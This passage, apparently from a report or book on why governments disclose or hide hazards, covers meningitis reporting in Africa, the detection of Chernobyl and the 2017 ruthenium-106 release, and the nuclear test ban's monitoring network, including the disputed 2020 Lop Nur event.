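Meningitis in Africa is an unusually good test case because the costs and benefits of reporting it changed at known dates. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses the yearly case counts that 54 African countries gave the WHO between 1966 and 2002.

In 1988, after a meningitis outbreak at the previous year's Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on people from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore expect trouble for its pilgrims. In 1996, after a large epidemic south of the Sahara, the WHO helped set up a group that supplied subsidised vaccine. To qualify, a country had to show that weekly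 cases in a district had passed an epidemic threshold.

The number of countries reporting any cases peaked in 1987, fell sharply after 1988 and rose again after 1996. While only the Hajj rules were in force, the share of countries reporting fell by an extra 5 percentage points a year, or two or three countries, compared with the trend before the rules. Once vaccine was available, the share rose by 6.2 points a year relative to the same baseline. Neither policy applied to measles, and reports of measles showed no significant change.

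The vaccine result is the stronger of the two. With measles as the comparison disease, the effect of the vaccine supply held up, at 6.6 points, but the effect of the Hajj rules shrank to 3.4 points and was only marginally significant. The Hajj effect looked larger in countries with Muslim populations, as one would expect, but judging by the number of observations in the table, the comparison group contained only six countries, too few to show a difference.

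Most of the fall after 1988 came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. The researchers suggest that Saudi officials would not have believed a belt country that suddenly reported no cases. This fits the model, since a country that everyone already suspects gains little by hiding an outbreak.

A simpler explanation is that the Hajj rules increased vaccination, which reduced the number of cases. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that vaccination should then have reduced reporting in the worst-affected countries too. This reply is weak because they counted whether a country reported any cases at all. Vaccinating pilgrims might eliminate a country's cases if it had three, but could hardly do so if it had three thousand.

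That explanation does not work for the rise after 1996, since vaccine supplies should have reduced the number of countries with cases. The WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis when the vaccine scheme began, which could have raised the numbers. But the method should have increased reporting most inside the belt, and the largest rise was outside it. The large epidemic of 1996 may also have made neighbouring governments look harder for cases. The researchers warn that a study of this kind cannot prove causation, and yearly counts cannot show whether countries reported faster.

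The scheme had little effect on countries with a heavy burden of meningitis, which were mostly reporting already. Laxminarayan and colleagues also cite yellow fever, where a shared vaccine stockpile appears to have improved reporting. In 2008, Indonesia explicitly demanded access to vaccines in return for samples of bird flu virus.

### Trade, politics and delay

Worsnop's later work tests the other part of the condition, the cost of sanctions, by measuring how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, summarise a finding that matches her study: countries that were more vulnerable to trade or travel barriers reported later, even after allowing for their capacity to detect outbreaks. So did countries whose governments faced stronger domestic opposition.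 This is probably the most direct evidence that governments sometimes choose to delay. Like the earlier timing studies, it leaves out outbreaks that governments hid successfully.

*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2022) concludes instead that countries with weak links to others have the most to fear from reporting an outbreak, and so the most reason to hide it. In Ge's model, other countries send more help and impose fewer restrictions when they have strong links to the country with the outbreak, because its losses hurt them too. The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations (IHR) should have changed the behaviour of weakly linked countries, because it let the WHO share outside reports without waiting for the government to confirm them.

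Ge tested this by counting entries in the WHO's Disease Outbreak News. Before the reform, countries with weak political ties to the United States had fewer entries than U.S. allies, and the gap narrowed afterwards. The number of outbreaks did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the difference was in reporting. The pattern also did not appear for economic ties.

Ge's finding on economic ties does not necessarily contradict Worsnop's on trade, because Worsnop measured how late reports were and Ge measured how many there were. Ge's count is also hard to interpret because the WHO publishes only a small selection of events, so more entries from a country could mean that the WHO had become more willing to publish about it, not that its government reported more. Ge's result is compatible with Kluberg and colleagues' finding of no clear gain in reporting speed if reluctant governments began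 to report more outbreaks but no sooner. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* had already predicted in general terms that the WHO's access to outside sources would weaken governments' incentive to hide outbreaks.

### What national officers say

Surveys of officials at the IHR's national focal points, however, have found little deliberate concealment. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify the WHO of a potential emergency. Most of their reasons were innocent, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad, but one was "maybe fear of its impact". *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* found no evidence of intentional non-compliance, though some officers worried about how the WHO might use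 what they told it.

These answers are self-reports too, and an officer has little to gain by admitting to a breach of international law. The officer may also not be the one who decides, since many focal points need approval from others. Officers probably answer questions about their worries more frankly than questions about their conduct. Those interviewed for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* feared that contacting the WHO early would cause unnecessary alarm, draw media attention and lead to travel or trade restrictions, which together are the sanction in the model.

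### Where the model is too simple

In the model, the government decides once, and nobody sanctions it afterwards if it keeps quiet and an epidemic follows. Malani and Laxminarayan justify this by arguing that other countries would not want to punish a country already suffering an epidemic. But other countries close borders to keep disease out, and they have strong reason to do so once an epidemic is obvious. In the example, if a failed concealment brings the same sanction of 400 on top of the epidemic, a silent government has a 50% chance of facing the sanction anyway. It now reports for any sanction up to 600, because the condition becomes *S* × [1 − *p*(0)] ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)] × *y*. This makes it harder to explain why governments hide outbreaks as often as they do. Perhaps they are too optimistic that an outbreak will die out by itself.

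Real governments can also delay the decision. A ministry with four cases of pneumonia can watch for another week, and in the example half of all outbreaks die out without help. Waiting is attractive because the government may avoid the sanction entirely, although help that comes a week later does less good. Much real concealment takes this form, but the model cannot represent it because it allows only a single choice between reporting and silence.

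The model also leaves out governments' reputations. The 2007 draft suggests exploring repeated play before drawing serious policy conclusions. In a repeated game, a government once caught hiding an outbreak would face heavier restrictions on suspicion for years, which would make later silence less attractive. Partners could in principle build a reputation for restraint in the same way, but they show little sign of doing so. According to *Provoking Barriers*, close to a quarter of states imposed barriers against the WHO's advice in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and a similar share did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

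Those barriers raise a more serious problem for the model, which assumes that partners restrict trade to contain disease. The WHO advised in 2009 that restrictions would not stop the virus from spreading. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that 47 states imposed them anyway to avoid losing support at home. If she is right, sanctions depend more on voters' fears than on the quality of the evidence, so a better test may not increase them much, and the warning about better tests is weaker. The basic condition still holds because it depends on the size of the sanction, not the motive.

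Private decisions also add to the cost of reporting an outbreak. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests (*Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*), partly because people chose to stay away. A treaty between governments cannot prevent tourists from cancelling.

The "country" in the model weighs national costs, but the leaders who actually decide bear only some of them. An epidemic may kill mostly poor people in a distant province, while a trade ban hurts exporters who fund the ruling party. *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* suggests that fear for leaders' popularity may have contributed to late reporting there. We can keep the condition by letting *y* and *S* stand for costs to the leader, but it is then harder to test, because nobody outside the cabinet can observe those costs. Medical help will also do less to encourage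 reporting if the leader cares little about the epidemic.

Local officials may also hide an outbreak from the capital. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, most of them in government health offices, and interviewed 16. Half of the 56 rated a lack of staff as a high-impact barrier to reporting, the largest share for any barrier. Economic and reputational worries also held back local reports, and the examples given include a tourist town that was unwilling to declare cholera. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so the study cannot show how common such cases are.

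The same condition can apply to the town, where the mayor weighs help from the capital against the loss of a tourist season. The capital takes the place of both the WHO and the trading partners. Unlike them, it controls both the help and the restrictions, so it can coordinate the two, for example by compensating hotels in a town that reports. If it instead punishes the mayor for reporting the outbreak, it may learn of it no earlier than the WHO does.

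## Radioactive releases detected abroad: Chernobyl 1986 and ruthenium-106 in 2017

Outsiders can detect radioactive material in the air more easily than a cluster of pneumonia cases. Detectors can pick up amounts far too small to harm anyone, and wind carries the material across borders within days. In April 1986, and again in autumn 2017, European countries found it in their air before any government had reported a release. The Soviet Union admitted the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on the day Sweden asked about it, but no government has admitted the 2017 release of ruthenium-106.

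### From the explosion to the announcement

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986. The plant's director reported an explosion and a fire but thought the reactor was undamaged, according to *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov*, written by a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. During the following night Moscow learned that the accident was much worse and that radioactivity was rising sharply. On Sunday afternoon buses began evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the plant. The government may have been misinformed for the first day, but after that it knew the accident was serious and still told its neighbours nothing for at least another 31 hours.

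Accounts of the alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant north of Stockholm, give different times because Swedish clocks ran two hours behind Moscow's.

| Event | Moscow time | Swedish time | Hours since the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor explodes | Saturday 1:23 a.m. | Friday 11:23 p.m. | 0 |
| Evacuation of Pripyat begins | Sunday 2 p.m. | Sunday noon | 37 |
| Alarm sounds at Forsmark | Monday, about 9 a.m. | Monday, about 7 a.m. | 56 |
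| Sweden's radiation institute hears of it | Monday, about noon | Monday, about 10 a.m. | 59 |
| Swedish scientists conclude that the source is a Soviet reactor | Monday, about 3 p.m. | Monday, about 1 p.m. | 62 |
| Soviet television announces the accident | Monday 9 p.m. | Monday 7 p.m. | 68 |

Soviet officials gave the times of the explosion and the evacuation at a press conference on 6 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials’ Misjudgment* (1986). The later Swedish times come from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

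A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned the agencies in charge of atomic energy, electric power and reactor safety. All three told him they had no explanation, according to Schmemann in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. Time magazine put the period of denial at six hours, which would date the first denial to about 3 p.m. in Moscow. Some of the officials may have been honest, since the head of the KGB told the Politburo that day that only a small circle of people knew. The energy ministry had less excuse, since it had sent the Politburo the first official report, as the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) notes.

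The Kyiv Post credits Sweden with helping to push Moscow into admitting the accident. The timing fits, but the Politburo's record, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), contains no mention of a Swedish inquiry. The party leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for a quick statement and several members agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. The record doesn't give the time of the meeting, but it quotes a radiation reading from nine that morning, so the members could have decided before the Swedish diplomat telephoned. An unnamed Soviet source told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Gorbachev had wanted to publish details but that a majority preferred to say as little as possible. Whichever account is right, at least one member expected foreigners to find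 out, and that expectation may have mattered more than the Swedish calls.

The announcement was four sentences long. It named the plant, admitted damage to one reactor, and mentioned aid to victims and a government commission. It left out when the accident had happened, how much radioactive material had escaped and whether the release was continuing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, heard from Moscow only on 29 April, according to its spokesman.

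### How Sweden ruled out its own reactors

Forsmark's managers first assumed the leak was at their own plant. One worker after another set off the radiation monitor, and the plant sent away between 600 and 800 people, depending on the account. But the contamination was on the shoes of people who had walked outside, while instruments in the reactor buildings and chimneys detected nothing unusual. Rainwater in a boat two or three kilometres away also contained radioactive iodine. Later that morning the Studsvik research centre, 200 km down the coast, reported abnormal levels, as did Finland and Denmark. The chimney instruments would have detected a leak from Forsmark large enough to reach all these places.

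Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests, much as the test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System does today. When its scientists heard about Forsmark at 12:15, they analysed the filter they had just collected in Stockholm. The ratios between several radioactive isotopes pointed to a reactor accident.

The ratio of iodine-131 to caesium-137 can distinguish a reactor release from a bomb test because a bomb makes its fission products instantly, while reactor fuel accumulates them over months or years. Iodine-131 loses half its activity in eight days and caesium-137 in thirty years, so in a reactor the iodine levels off while the caesium keeps building up. By a rough calculation, the iodine would be several hundred times as active as the caesium five days after a bomb test. On 30 April 1986, Swedish scientists measured a ratio of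 about five on the ground.

Caesium-134 gives a second check. It forms when neutrons strike stable caesium, which appears only as other fission products decay. A bomb's neutrons are gone before that caesium exists, so a bomb makes almost no caesium-134. Its activity in the Swedish fallout was about 60% that of caesium-137.

Every morning, Sweden's weather service calculated the paths by which air had reached the filter stations and sent them to the defence institute. That morning the paths ran back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which excluded every Swedish reactor and left five candidate sites, all in the Soviet Union: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. According to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*, suspicion fell first on Ignalina, in Lithuania, which was much closer. Six hours after the alarm, Sweden had correctly identified the country and the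 kind of accident, though not the plant, and could put its question to the Soviet government.

Air force planes took air samples at altitudes up to 12 km that afternoon, partly to exclude the remote possibility that a nuclear-powered satellite had fallen to earth. Helicopter measurements that evening found the cloud between 200 and 1,000 metres above the sea, low enough to have drifted from an accident on the ground.

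Christer Persson, a meteorologist in Sweden, had done his own calculation of the air's path and faxed it to the radiation institute. Forty years later he told the Kyiv Post that he began to doubt himself as Moscow's denials continued. He feared he had made a mistake and caused a political crisis with a superpower.

Sweden could also have noticed the cloud sooner. Its 25 permanent gamma-ray stations recorded continuously, and the readings at some of them began to rise on Sunday 27 April, up to a day before contamination on a worker's shoes prompted anyone to check. The defence institute normally changed its filters three times a week.

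### The Convention on Early Notification

Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, complained on 28 April that whoever was responsible had ignored international agreements on warnings. No worldwide treaty then required countries to give such warnings. Countries agreed on one within five months, and it took effect on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties, including Russia.

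Under the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility must "forthwith" report the accident's nature, time and place to the IAEA and to every state that the release has physically affected or may affect. It must then promptly send the fuller data that the International Law Commission later cited as a model, along with weather forecasts, its own radiation measurements and the protective steps it is taking. The IAEA passes the notification on to all parties and keeps a contact point open at all hours.

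The convention covers accidents involving any nuclear reactor, fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear material, and isotopes used in medicine, industry, research or satellites. The list does not include nuclear weapons, and states "may" notify others of accidents it does not cover.

Within that scope, the owner itself judges whether a release must be reported. The duty applies only when a release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The text sets no numerical threshold for this significance, so an operator that considers a release harmless abroad can conclude that it has nothing to report. The owner need share only the data then available to it, and may send them in confidence. Notification must be made "forthwith", but the text sets no limit in hours, unlike the International Health Regulations, which set a limit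 of 24 hours.

The convention's largest gap concerns hazard owners that stay silent. It obliges a state to answer questions from affected neighbours once that state is providing information about an accident, but it gives the IAEA no equivalent of the WHO's verification request. A neighbour that suspects a breach can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only against a state that accepted this on joining. China, for example, did not.

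The convention provides for independent detection in only one limited case. If a state without nuclear activities borders a state with a nuclear programme that is not a party to the convention, the IAEA must, on request, study the feasibility of a radiation monitoring system.

### Ruthenium-106, autumn 2017

At the end of September 2017, air filters in several European countries began to pick up ruthenium-106, a fission product that loses half its activity in about a year. The IAEA's emergency centre asked governments for their measurements. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports concentrations from 0.8 millionths of a becquerel to 145 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The highest figure is about one seventy-fifth of the peak for iodine-131 on Stockholm's filters in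 1986. The comparison is rough because the two isotopes do different harm, but nobody outside the immediate area of the release was in danger.

The ruthenium detected in 2017 was accompanied by almost no other radioactive material. A damaged reactor would have released iodine and caesium as well, so the source was more likely a plant that had already separated ruthenium from other fission products. Zok, Sterba and Steinhauser (2018), in *Chemical and radioanalytical investigations of 106Ru-containing air filters from Vienna*, tested for 28 elements and found nothing else unusual in the dust. This is weak evidence against explanations in which a large object melted or burned, though the tests could have missed small traces.

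To find the source, researchers ran weather models backwards from the stations, much as the Swedes had done by simpler means in 1986. For each station, the model calculates where the air had been and how much a release there would have been diluted on the way. Suppose, as an invented example, that for every terabecquerel (a trillion becquerels) released at site A, the model predicts a reading of 0.2 at a station in Romania and 0.02 at one in Austria. If the stations record 50 and 5, a release of 250 terabecquerels at A would explain both. For site B, the model predicts 0.1 at each station. B is a poor fit because the Romanian reading would require a release of 500 terabecquerels and the Austrian one only 50. Repeating this comparison for many sites, release times and stations gives the most likely place and an estimate of the amount released.

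The method cannot easily distinguish between sites along the same wind path, because they fit the measurements almost equally well. Sampling time also affects the measurements. If the cloud passes in a day, a filter that runs for a week records only a seventh of the true concentration, and European stations sampled for very different periods. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, corrected for this by estimating how long the cloud had stayed over each station.

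Masson and colleagues placed the release in Russia's southern Urals on 25 or 26 September and estimated it at about 250 terabecquerels. France's radiation institute, where Masson worked, had earlier given a range of 100 to 300 terabecquerels. Chernobyl released about seven thousand times as much in iodine-131 alone, but a release of 250 terabecquerels is still a serious accident for people nearby.

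Mayak, a large complex in the southern Urals, reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. From the small trace of ruthenium-103, which decays much faster than ruthenium-106, Masson's team calculated that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years before the release. Reprocessing plants usually let fuel cool for longer. However, a neutrino experiment in Italy had ordered a strong source of cerium-144 from Mayak, which required young fuel because cerium-144 also decays quickly. Masson and colleagues suggested that the accident happened during this work. The experiment's backers cancelled it in early 2018 because Mayak could not supply the source, which is consistent with the suggestion but does not prove it.

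Later laboratory work strengthened the case that the ruthenium did not come from making plutonium for weapons. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured the stable ruthenium on the filters and found isotope proportions that do not occur in nature but match spent fuel from a Russian type of power reactor.

Russia has denied responsibility throughout. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, reported no leak at any of its plants. In November 2017 Russia's own weather service published figures for Argayash, a settlement about 30 km from Mayak, where ruthenium-106 had reached nearly a thousand times the previous month's level. The service said the amounts were harmless, and Mayak denied being the source. A Russian inquiry suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up, but the IAEA knew of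 no satellite carrying ruthenium that had come down at that time. A commission of Russian and European experts met in 2018 but did not agree on a source.

The public record has changed little since 2020. Russia still denies an accident, so there is no official account of where the release began, what went wrong or whether it exposed anyone nearby.

### What the air could not show

Outsiders could not learn the cause of either release from air filters. On the day of the Chernobyl announcement, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) included explanations from two people who had only fallout and news reports to go on. A Western diplomat in Moscow said the operators might simply have been releasing pressure, while an American physicist guessed that the fuel had melted.

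A hazard owner with a record of concealment may also be disbelieved when it tells the truth, as the Soviet Union was after Chernobyl. American intelligence analysts called the official death toll of two "preposterous" and assumed that about a hundred people had been close to the reactor. Two was the right figure for the first day, although 28 more people later died of radiation sickness.

Neighbouring countries could not tell whether the Chernobyl fire was out. Sweden could test its own grass and milk for radioactivity and decide from the results to keep cows indoors, without help from Moscow, but it could not predict a second cloud, which brought another, smaller peak around 9 May.

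Knowing the cause mattered most for preventing another accident. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020) shows from Politburo records that by July 1986 the Politburo knew the reactor's design was at fault as well as the staff. The IAEA's first report, also from 1986, put most of the blame on the operators, and its experts revised this only in 1992. Ignalina, the plant Sweden had first suspected, ran reactors of the same type, so a warning about the design would have been more useful to Sweden than the announcement of the accident.

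After the ruthenium release, outsiders knew a good deal about the fuel but nothing about the people who had been handling it. They still don't know whether the fault that caused the release still exists.

### Why the two cases ended differently

The size of the harm is probably the main reason the Soviet Union admitted its accident and Russia did not. Chernobyl's reactor was still burning when Sweden asked about the radiation, and the government had evacuated a town of 45,000 people. The ruthenium escaped in a short burst and was gone before the first filters reached a laboratory. Both outcomes fit Malani and Laxminarayan's reporting condition, which weighs the outside help a report brings against the sanctions it adds. By Monday evening in 1986, several countries had measured the cloud and suspected the Soviet Union, so an admission added little to the damage already done. In 2017 outsiders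 had nothing left to help with, and suspicion brought no trade bans or closed borders. Admission would have exposed a plant that serves both military and civilian customers, so denial did Russia less harm, even after most experts had stopped believing it.

The convention also gives states more room to stay silent about small releases. Chernobyl was plainly significant for other states, but Russia could argue that the ruthenium was not, since European authorities were telling their publics that the levels were harmless. That argument might be right in law, but a government that relied on it would be admitting that a release took place.

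The strength of the evidence about the source only partly explains the different outcomes in 1986 and 2017. The evidence against a site in the southern Urals eventually became much more detailed than Sweden's evidence in 1986, when five plants were possible sources and the one thought most likely was the wrong one. But Sweden reached its conclusion within hours, while the release was still going on, whereas the French institute published its estimate in November, about six weeks after the event. Rosatom could also point out that some stations in Romania had recorded higher concentrations than stations in Russia. This is weak evidence about the source, because readings depend on where the cloud travelled and where the instruments are, but it was enough to keep the public argument going.

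The Soviet and Russian governments also faced different questions. In 1986, Sweden asked particular Soviet agencies whether an accident had happened at their facilities, and each had to answer yes or no to a diplomat who would report back the same day. In 2017, the IAEA asked governments across Europe for measurements to decide whether anyone needed protection, and a state could supply some readings without explaining them.

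Giving the IAEA a power like the WHO's to demand an answer within a day would close that gap. It would place little burden on states, and it would put an official denial on the record for scientists to test. It might not have produced an admission in 2017. When the WHO asked about the Irkutsk laboratory worker, Russia answered but did not share the laboratory's records.

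## The nuclear test ban's monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. A government that broke the ban would have no interest in reporting itself, so the negotiators planned a network of instruments, the International Monitoring System (IMS), to find explosions without the tester's help. The IMS sends all its readings to one data centre in Vienna, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). By contrast, Sweden had to rely on its own air filters in 1986, and researchers had to collect ruthenium-106 readings from many national authorities in 2017.

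### Four kinds of station

When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The 170 seismic stations record vibrations in the ground and are the main means of finding underground tests. Eleven hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the sea, where sound can travel thousands of kilometres. Sixty infrasound stations pick up pressure waves in the air that are too low in pitch for people to hear, such as those from a blast in the atmosphere. The other 80 stations test the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to measure radioactive xenon gas.

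Only the stations that detect radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The others show where and when an explosion happened and roughly how large it was, but a large enough conventional explosion would produce much the same signal.

In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities, including laboratories, out of a planned 337. An infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, which would make 308 if nothing else had changed. The certified total slightly understates what the network can record, since the Palmer station had been sending data since March, but it can also overstate it, because a certified station may break down. The network achieved full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time only in 2026,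 after a damaged station was repaired, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the data centre processes seismic recordings. Software compares the strength of the latest few seconds with that of a longer stretch before them, and logs a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are *arrays*, groups of sensors whose recordings the software adds together to partly cancel random noise. In theory, sixteen sensors can make a faint signal four times as clear as one sensor would, though the real gain is smaller.

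The software then looks for a single place, time and magnitude that would explain the signals at several stations. After three rounds, human analysts check the result and produce the *Reviewed Event Bulletin*. About 60% of the events in the bulletin start as the software's suggestions, and analysts find the rest. Member states receive the raw recordings as well as the bulletin, so they can do their own analysis.

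Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes mainly by the kinds of wave they produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which makes strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes stronger shear waves. Depth also helps, since nobody can place a bomb 20 km underground. Where a region has had both tests and earthquakes, analysts can compare a new recording with old ones. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, did this for a magnitude 4.8 event near China's test site and found that its waveforms looked more like those of the region's earthquakes than those of China's past tests.

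### North Korea's test of February 2013

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, and the IMS detected all of them. The third, on 12 February 2013, left the most complete record.

| Step | Time after the explosion |
|---|---|
| First seismic stations record the shock | Minutes |
| Member states receive an automatic estimate of time, place and magnitude | Just over an hour |
| North Korea announces the test | Later the same day |
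| A station at Takasaki, in Japan, collects radioactive xenon | 55 days |
| The CTBTO announces the xenon finding | 70 days |

Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded the explosion, whose magnitude was about 4.9. The signals showed an explosion at the site of the two earlier tests, but could not show that it was nuclear.

The xenon evidence took by far the longest to arrive. Air can travel the 1,000 km from the test site to Takasaki in a few days, so the gas had probably stayed underground for most of the 55 days. As with the ruthenium in 2017, scientists could date the gas by comparing isotopes that decay at different speeds. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and xenon-131m about twelve. After 55 days, less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remains, but at least a few per cent of the xenon-131m. The proportions at Takasaki matched fission more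 than 50 days earlier, and weather models showed that the gas could have come from the test site. Reactors also produce xenon, so the match was strong evidence but not proof.

Radioactive evidence was also the evidence most likely to be missing. Xenon from North Korea's first test, in 2006, reached a station in northern Canada in about two weeks. The network found none after the second test, in 2009, and the results after the 2016 and 2017 tests were ambiguous at best. This caused little dispute because the explosions were large and North Korea reported them itself, to impress other countries rather than warn them. A country that wanted to hide a test would not provide that confirmation.

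### Who runs the stations, and who can stop them

The International Monitoring System (IMS) is designed to detect nuclear tests without the tester's cooperation. However, governments host its instruments, and the tester may be one of those governments.

The host country holds the instrument. The CTBTO sets the technical requirements and certifies the station, while local operators run it. The centre in Alaska that built the Palmer station runs 22 IMS stations for the United States. The network provides better access to raw data than any other regime in the earlier chapters, since the recordings go to every signatory, including rivals of the country that made them. The CTBTO can publicly describe what its stations recorded, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about an event to the member states, as Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*.

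The host country can also switch a station off. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a navy test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Rosatom said its staff had been working on a rocket engine with an isotope power source, while American officials suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Four IMS stations registered the blast. On 10 August the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August.

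Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the operators had reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, argued that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was not the CTBTO's business. Outside experts suspected that Russia wanted to hide which isotopes had escaped, because these would show what kind of device had exploded.

The first two explanations fit together badly. If a fault had stopped the data, the government would not have needed to defend its right to withhold it. Ryabkov did have a legal point, because the treaty was not in force. The timing counts against an innocent fault, as it did with the American air monitors that stopped reporting on polluted days. But a shared communications failure could have cut off several stations at once, and nobody has shown that anyone ordered them to stop transmitting. By 20 August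 at least two Russian stations were working again and sending their stored readings. Less than a week later, Russia's weather service reported finding isotopes near the site, including short-lived fission products, which pointed to a reactor.

The IMS requires each station to be online at least 98% of the time. Over a year, that allows about seven days offline, so a station could be off during the week of a test and still comply. The many stations in other countries provide better protection because the host can't switch them off. In 2020 the United States accused China of often blocking data from its own stations. The CTBTO replied that an interruption that began in 2018 had ended in August 2019.

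Russia has since finished its part of the network. Robert Floyd, who now heads the CTBTO, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia operates its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna. He said this three years after Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty, so the withdrawal did not end its cooperation. Funding is also voluntary in practice. Member states pay for the network, and in August 2026 the American contribution for the year was still outstanding, according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP.

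### What happened near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020

In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Conference circulated the speech as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). DiNanno also claimed that China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had hidden its activities by *decoupling*, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy shakes the surrounding rock.

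The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its stations had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged test as 09:18 UTC and its magnitude as 2.75. Floyd then said that the IMS had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. He said that both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest explosion the system can reliably identify, and that their cause could not be determined from these data alone.

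Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO mentioned the two events only in its second statement. The statements are compatible, since a station can record a signal that does not look like a nuclear test. The most likely explanation is that the analysts had no reason to look at 09:18 until somebody named the time. Only one station, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded the signal clearly enough to be useful, and the bulletin needs data from several. Kitov confirms that the bulletin's only event in the area that day was a much larger one at 10:38. This is evidently the magnitude 4.1 event that CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* places about 200 km from the test site and considers unlikely to be related to it.

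Kitov also searched the recordings for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals resembling those of known past events. The search found 30 possible events, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most came during working hours and from places with a record of activity, which suggests mining and other industry. Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test and did not identify any of the events as the test. The software's results still needed an analyst's review, but they show how many small tremors the official bulletin leaves out.

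Experts disagreed about what caused the 09:18 signal. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion, although a week later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion", according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look the same when only one station has good data. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

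SWP takes the accusation more seriously, though it too calls the evidence inconclusive. It interprets the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. The CTBTO's coordinates do not fit this interpretation, because they put the two events about 60 km apart, and a cavity collapses where the explosion was. Osugi calculates that they also put both events more than 100 km from the test site, whereas SWP puts the source beneath the site. Positions based on one station may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the coordinates neither rule out nor support a collapse. Yeaw described a single explosion.

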